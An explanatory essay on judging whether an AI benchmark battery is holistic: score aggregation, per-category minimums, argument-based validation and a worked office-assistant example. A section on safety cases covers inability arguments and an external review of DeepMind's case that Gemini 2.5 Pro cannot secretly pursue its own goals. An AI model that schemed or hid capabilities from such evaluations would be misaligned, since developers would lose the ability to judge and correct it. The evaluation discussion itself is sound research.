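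These figures are worst cases, found by a program that searched for the most damaging noise and could scramble about 99% of a test's answers. No real benchmark would have that much noise. When the program had to leave at least half of each test intact, the figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%. The trade-off is also partly a mathematical necessity, because changing the weights can't alter the order if all the tests rank the models identically. The company should therefore keep its varied tests, recalculate the total under several reasonable sets of weights, and call two models tied if they change places.

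In both of the big indexes, a model's score depends partly on the other models. Epoch refits all its scores together, so adding a new model can slightly change the scores of old ones. GPT-6 Astra had 166 in Lee's comparison and 169 in the November newsletter. The Artificial Analysis index includes AA-Briefcase, which compares models in pairs, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's result when the model joins the index.

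One advantage of win rates over averages is that they are harder for developers to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard a developer would have to train on to put its model first. The median was 13 tasks when models were ranked by average score and 22 when they were ranked by win rate. A huge lead on one task can raise a model's average a lot, but it earns no more wins than a narrow lead.

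### When to publish both, and when to set minimums

The company should publish both a single number and a profile if some readers want to compare products and others want to know what this one can do. The profile should come with the weights used to calculate the single number, so that a buyer who cares mostly about invoices can calculate a different total. The single number is enough for following progress over several years or cutting a list of 40 models to five. The company needs the profile to make the final choice among those five and to write any warning to customers.

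The developer should set a minimum score for a category when the product depends on that ability and nothing else can make up for a weakness in it. Artificial Analysis already does something like this within single tasks in AutomationBench-AA, where an agent that breaks a rule gets zero however much of the work it finished. But the index then averages those results, so a model can still offset its zeros with higher scores elsewhere.

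Setting a minimum score for each category requires more test items than setting a minimum for the average. Suppose the company requires 90% in each of ten categories, with 200 items in each, and the model's true success rate is 92% in all ten. The model has about a 12% chance of falling short in any one category by chance, so it has about a 70% chance of failing at least one. With 1,000 items per category, the chance of failing at least one falls to about 10%. Small tests also pass weak models. With 200 items, a model whose true rate is 88% in one category would pass that category more than a fifth of the time. The company can save money by running 200 items first and writing more only for categories where the model scores close to 90%.

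The minimums can differ. This company might require 97% on dates and 70% on analogies, because a customer will notice a bad analogy but may not notice a wrong date until the meeting has passed.

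## How can one argue that a battery is holistic?

Minimum scores don't help with a category that nobody tests. Before the company calls its battery holistic, it has to argue that the battery covers the abilities relevant to a stated purpose, and name the abilities it leaves out. Some researchers think such an argument can't succeed for a general-purpose model.

### The museum of everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that a high benchmark score can't stand for general ability, though researchers treat some benchmarks as measures of it. Any benchmark is a finite set of items that particular people chose at a particular time, and adding more items wouldn't change that. The paper compares these benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 children's book about the Sesame Street character Grover. The museum is supposed to contain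 everything in the world, but after rooms for things such as carrots and tall things, Grover finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors.

Their examples show how arbitrary the choices can be. GLUE's designers collected 30 proposals for language tasks by informally surveying colleagues, and rejected some because of licensing problems or awkward formats. The final set had no tasks on pragmatics, the study of what people mean beyond their literal words. ImageNet's creators hoped its labelled photographs would map the entire world of objects, but one analysis traced 45% of the images to the United States and only about 1% each to China and India.

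Better choices would make a benchmark less arbitrary, but it would still be finite. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is also finite, but it works because the pollster knows who can vote and can pick voters at random. There is no list of everything people might ask a model, so nobody can pick from it at random, but a company can pick at random from the requests that office staff sent during a trial in October. The objection therefore defeats the claim that a battery measures general ability, but not a claim limited to a purpose, a population of uses and a date. Raji and colleagues themselves recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks with a clear scope.

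*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* gives a template for limited claims about the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For the company, this could be the share of correct meeting times in English requests from office customers in autumn 2026. A developer that releases a model for any use can make one such claim for each use it has sampled, but together these claims will not cover every use.

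### From answers to a decision

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, describes how to make a limited claim and check it. The method, known as argument-based validation, has two parts. Testers first write down what they want to conclude from the scores and what they will use them for, with every inference on the way. They then look for evidence for and against each inference. *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for people who design medical training, describes four inferences that almost any test relies on. Here they are for the company's questions about time:

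| Inference | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the answers to a score: the marks are right | People mark 100 answers again and agree with the program | The program rejects "quarter past twelve" |
| From this score to similar questions: 98% here means about 98% on others like them | The testers drew the questions at random and kept them secret | The model saw the questions in training |
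| From the test to real work: the model also gets times right in customers' calendars | Staff check 300 meetings from the trial | Errors double when a calendar has two time zones |
| From real work to a decision: the model is good enough to sell for scheduling | Customers say what a missed meeting costs them | A hospital wants it for operating theatres, where 2% of errors is far too many |

Kane's method requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt it to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They borrow Kane's comparison of an argument to a bridge, which is unusable if one span fails, however strong the others are. If part of the argument fails, they advise making a less ambitious claim.

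In one of their examples, researchers rebuilt the ImageNet dataset by the original method, and models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but ranked in the same order. ImageNet scores are therefore poor evidence of how often a model will mislabel other photographs, but good evidence of which model will do better. Similarly, if customers' calendars turn out to be harder than the test, the company may still know which of two models is better at scheduling, but it can't promise an error rate.

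Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that theories of validity confuse what a score means with whether anyone should act on it. Even if the company is right that its tutor finds 95% of pupils' mistakes, a school could be right not to buy it if its teachers would then stop checking homework themselves. Kane's chain can accommodate this if the company treats the decision to use the tutor as a separate step with its own evidence.

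### Claims about jobs and claims about abilities

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about an AI system that concern a criterion, which testers can measure directly, from those that concern a construct, which is an abstract ability. The claim that an assistant reasons well about time concerns a construct and needs much more support than the claim that it puts meetings at the right time, which concerns a criterion.

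They show the difference with GPQA, the benchmark of graduate-level science questions:

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | What the claim needs |
| --- | --- |
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | The questions cover those subjects, and the result holds for new questions |
| The model can answer graduate-level questions in specialised sciences | In addition, GPQA scores predict results on an accepted standard, such as real graduate exams |
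| The model has a general ability to reason | In addition, GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning and don't just reflect knowledge or memory |

The evidence published with GPQA supports the claim about multiple-choice questions reasonably well. Salaudeen and colleagues found no comparison with other reasoning tests, so the claim about general reasoning was unverified. The demand ratings described earlier make the general claim look even weaker, because they suggest that one small model lost marks on GPQA for lack of scientific knowledge.

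A company that makes promises only about the jobs on its list can test those jobs directly and use the reasoning categories to find out why the model fails. It needs a claim about abilities to say anything about unlisted jobs. It might argue, for instance, that the model reasons well about time and will therefore handle a new kind of staff rota. That argument depends on a theory of how the ability relates to the tasks. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI evaluation has no explicit map from abilities to tasks, and Freiesleben and Zezulka doubt that theories of human thinking can simply be used instead. A promise about unlisted jobs will therefore be weaker than one about listed jobs, even if the same battery supports both.

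### From failed tests to a lack of ability

Testers who want to show that a model can't do something can put their reasoning into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators and railways have long written safety cases.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual form of an "inability argument". A red team lists the strategies by which people or the model itself could cause unacceptable harm. It then designs proxy tasks, which are easier to run than the real thing and which a model would have to manage if it could carry out those strategies. The developer shows that the model fails the proxy tasks even after training on examples of success. In outline:

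1. If the model could cause the harm, it could do at least one of the proxy tasks.
2. It can't do any of them.
3. So it can't cause the harm.

The conclusion follows, but the first premise is true only if the tasks cover every way to succeed. If they all involve finding flaws in software, a model might fail them and still help a criminal write emails that trick employees into giving away their passwords. *Safety Cases* therefore includes a separate claim that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and AI systems it tries to anticipate.

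Missing one case matters less when arguing that a model can do something than when arguing that it can't. If the assistant handles 98% of a random sample of meetings correctly, one strange kind of meeting that the testers overlooked will hardly change the average. But a claim that a model can't carry out a cyberattack is false if the testers overlooked even one way it could.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through such an argument for cyberattacks. It divides attacks into known and new kinds. For the known kinds, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, and tests at least the easiest ones, assuming that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so the developer watches for them after release and has plans for revising the argument and taking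 the system offline quickly.

Known and new attacks together cover all attacks by definition. The developer doesn't learn from this what the new attacks will be, but at least has a plan for them. Goemans and colleagues assume some other claims of completeness without evidence, including the claim that they have identified every main reason why a test might understate a model's ability. They say that this kind of uncertainty is perhaps the core challenge for safety cases.

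An outside team found the same difficulty in a real case. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument. They judged that the model's failures moderately supported the narrow claim that it couldn't reliably do what the tests required, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also argued that the abilities DeepMind had tested might not be necessary for severe harm, since in past accidents a single faulty software change did enormous damage without anyone hiding anything. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an argument explicit enough to criticise.

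### The argument for the office assistant

The company can now write out its own argument. The numbers below are invented. It starts with the claim:

> From January to June 2027, the assistant, with the settings and tools that customers get, will correctly handle at least 90% of the requests it receives from office staff and from pupils learning mathematics.

**Where the categories come from.** The company used its six planned jobs, the demands of its test questions and a list of human abilities. It gives a reason for each decision:

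| Ability | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction | Test | Staff ask whether an expense fits the policy |
| Mathematics, including counting | Test | Invoices and fractions require it |
| Time | Test, minimum 97% | Staff arrange meetings and shifts |
| Planning | Test | Meetings compete for the same rooms and people |
| Cause and effect; abduction | Test | Managers ask why sales fell |
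| Other minds | Test | The tutor has to work out what a pupil wrongly believes |
| Own limits | Test within every job | Users need to know which answers to check |
| Induction | Test | Customers will ask for sales forecasts |
| Space | Test | Pupils do geometry |
| Analogy | Test, minimum 70% | The tutor explains by analogy |
| Everyday physics | Leave out | No planned job uses it |
| Hearing | Leave out | The product has no microphone |
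| Welsh | Leave out | The company has no Welsh-speaking testers |

Anyone can challenge this table by naming a job that needs an omitted ability. For example, a model needs everyday physics to tell an office manager how to stack heavy boxes in a cupboard. The reason for leaving out Welsh is also much weaker than the reason for leaving out hearing. Hearing is irrelevant without a microphone, but some customers will write in Welsh whether or not the company can test it. Welsh must therefore also appear in the list of gaps.

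**Facets and difficulty.** The testers divide reasoning about time into facets: order, durations, shifts past midnight and time zones. For each facet, they draw typical questions at random from the trial requests, add harder ones, and ask some very easy ones many times. Because people chose the facets, the list can miss differences that affect the model's accuracy. For example, nobody would have thought to test counting mangoes separately from counting airedales. If the wrong answers cluster in a way the list doesn't predict, the testers have to revise the list.

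To check that each test measures its category, the testers ask the same questions in two formats, change names and numbers, read the wrong answers, and confirm that scores fall when they plant a fault in the model. They also compare the time scores with the staff's checks of the 300 meetings. This evidence is good for time and arithmetic but much weaker for abduction, where several explanations may be reasonable and the testers have few other good tests for comparison. Planting a fault also shows only that the test can catch a fault somebody thought of.

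To find gaps in the battery, the testers ask outsiders to try to break the assistant, use a second language model to generate tasks, and estimate how many requests are of types they haven't seen. The estimate holds only for customers like those in the trial.

The rule for combining scores requires the model to reach every minimum, and requires its average, weighted by how often customers need each job, to support the 90% claim. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), which makes a validation argument for its own benchmark, treats a rule for combining results as a new use of them that needs its own evidence. The company's evidence is the number of requests for each job in the trial and what customers say about how serious mistakes are. If the mix of requests changes, the weights have to change too.

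**What is untested.** Out of every 100 requests in the trial, 4 were in Welsh and 3 were about science, which pupils asked about even though the company doesn't sell science lessons. The company estimates that another 3 in 100 will be of types nobody has seen. That leaves 90 of a tested kind, and the model handles 96% of those correctly. Its overall success is therefore somewhere between

0.90 × 96% = 86.4%

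and

86.4% + 10% = 96.4%.

The company can't claim 90%, even though every test went well. It could write tests for Welsh and science, or it could have the assistant decline those requests and limit the claim to the requests it accepts. The assistant would then handle at least 86.4 of the remaining 93 requests in every 100 correctly, which is 92.9%, so the claim would hold. But the product would be less useful, and the company would also need to test whether the assistant recognises the requests it should decline.

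**When to withdraw the claim.** The claim lapses at the end of June, or sooner if the company changes the model, the tools or the settings. Staff also check 500 random requests a month, and the company withdraws the claim if the model answers fewer than 450 correctly. This check would catch a drop in the true success rate from 93% to 87% in about 97% of months, and would give a false alarm in fewer than 1% of months if the rate stayed at 93%. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found no such statement in it, and wanted developers to say how long an argument is valid and what observations would make them give it up.

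Even with good conditions for withdrawal, people can exaggerate the result. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) notes that a validity argument can support a score for one use without showing whether somebody has since turned it into a larger claim. If the sales department advertises "proven reasoning ability", the argument doesn't support that claim. The company should print the purpose, the date and the gaps next to the score.

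### Where the argument is weakest

Suppose the company is 95% sure of each of nine independent steps. Its confidence in the whole argument is then 0.95⁹, or about 63%. If it is instead 99% sure of eight steps and 70% sure of the ninth, the total is similar, about 65%, but strengthening the weak step would help most. Raising confidence in that step to 90% would bring the total to about 83%, while becoming certain of the other eight would bring it only to 70%.

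Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to claims in this way. DeepMind's reviewers decided against publishing numbers because the estimates would have been very subjective and the evidence overlapped. The calculation is more useful to the company for deciding what to work on next than for publicly reporting 65% confidence.

The weakest step is almost certainly the search for gaps. The company can support most of the other steps with positive results, such as marks that people confirmed or a planted fault that lowered a score. It can support the claim that nothing important is missing only by searching hard and finding nothing, and the people who search tend to have the same blind spots as the people who wrote the tests. More questions about dates would not help, so the money would be better spent on a trial with different customers, rewards for outsiders who find an omitted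 ability, and the monthly check, which can catch a gap that everyone has missed.

A developer that releases a model to the public has a weaker argument at an earlier step, because it can't state the population of uses and so has nothing to measure the battery's gaps against.

### Three arguments that are not enough

A battery with many tests is not necessarily holistic, although companies often defend theirs by citing the number of tests. A hundred benchmarks of school mathematics, for example, would not test how well a model handles customer complaints.

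High correlations between tests aren't enough either, as the example of model F showed.

Agreement among experts is better evidence that a test's questions are relevant than that nothing is missing, because experts usually react to a list they are given. It is also weak evidence that a score justifies a decision. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* describes a test for people who prepare surgical robots. More than 50 experts from 13 countries had agreed on its content, and independent raters supported its scoring. The paper still concludes that the evidence justifies using the test for feedback during training, but not yet for accreditation.

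Each of these facts can support a step in the company's argument, but none of them replaces the other steps.

### How rarely anyone makes the argument

Kearns says that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. A review by Bean and colleagues, in which 29 experts took part, gives an idea of how often researchers do more than this. It covered 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

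Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and even suggesting that the design captured users' intentions better could be enough to count. Some papers compared their results with another benchmark of something similar (35.2%), some with people (32.4%) and some with a more realistic setting (31.2%). To compare models, 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

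The reviewers also recorded how each benchmark's makers had chosen their questions. Many used more than one method:

| Method | Used at least partly | Used alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted: define the range of tasks and pick items from it deliberately | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: keep the items that meet set rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: take what is easily available | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |
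| Random: define the range of tasks and draw from it by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

(The review treats the 27.0% as the total for convenience sampling in one place and as an addition to the 12.3% in another.) Deliberate choice is a good way to look for weaknesses, but the comparison with an opinion poll depends on random sampling, which at most about one benchmark in six used. For the rest, one needs a further argument to infer a score on similar questions from a score on these.

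These percentages are approximate, because one expert did the main review of most papers. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review covers individual published benchmarks, not the private batteries that developers run before a release. A battery needs more argument than a benchmark, because developers have to defend their choice of tests as well as the tests themselves. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which collected recommendations from 52 studies of AI evaluation, found agreement that reporting is one of the field's weak points.

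People who test schoolchildren have shown that publishing such an argument is practical. Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* describes how Steve Ferrara and colleagues at the testing organisation Cognia built a test's technical documentation around a validity argument. The documentation ends with a "validity scorecard" that sums up the evidence so far and how well it supports each intended use. A system card of more than 200 pages could include a similar scorecard.
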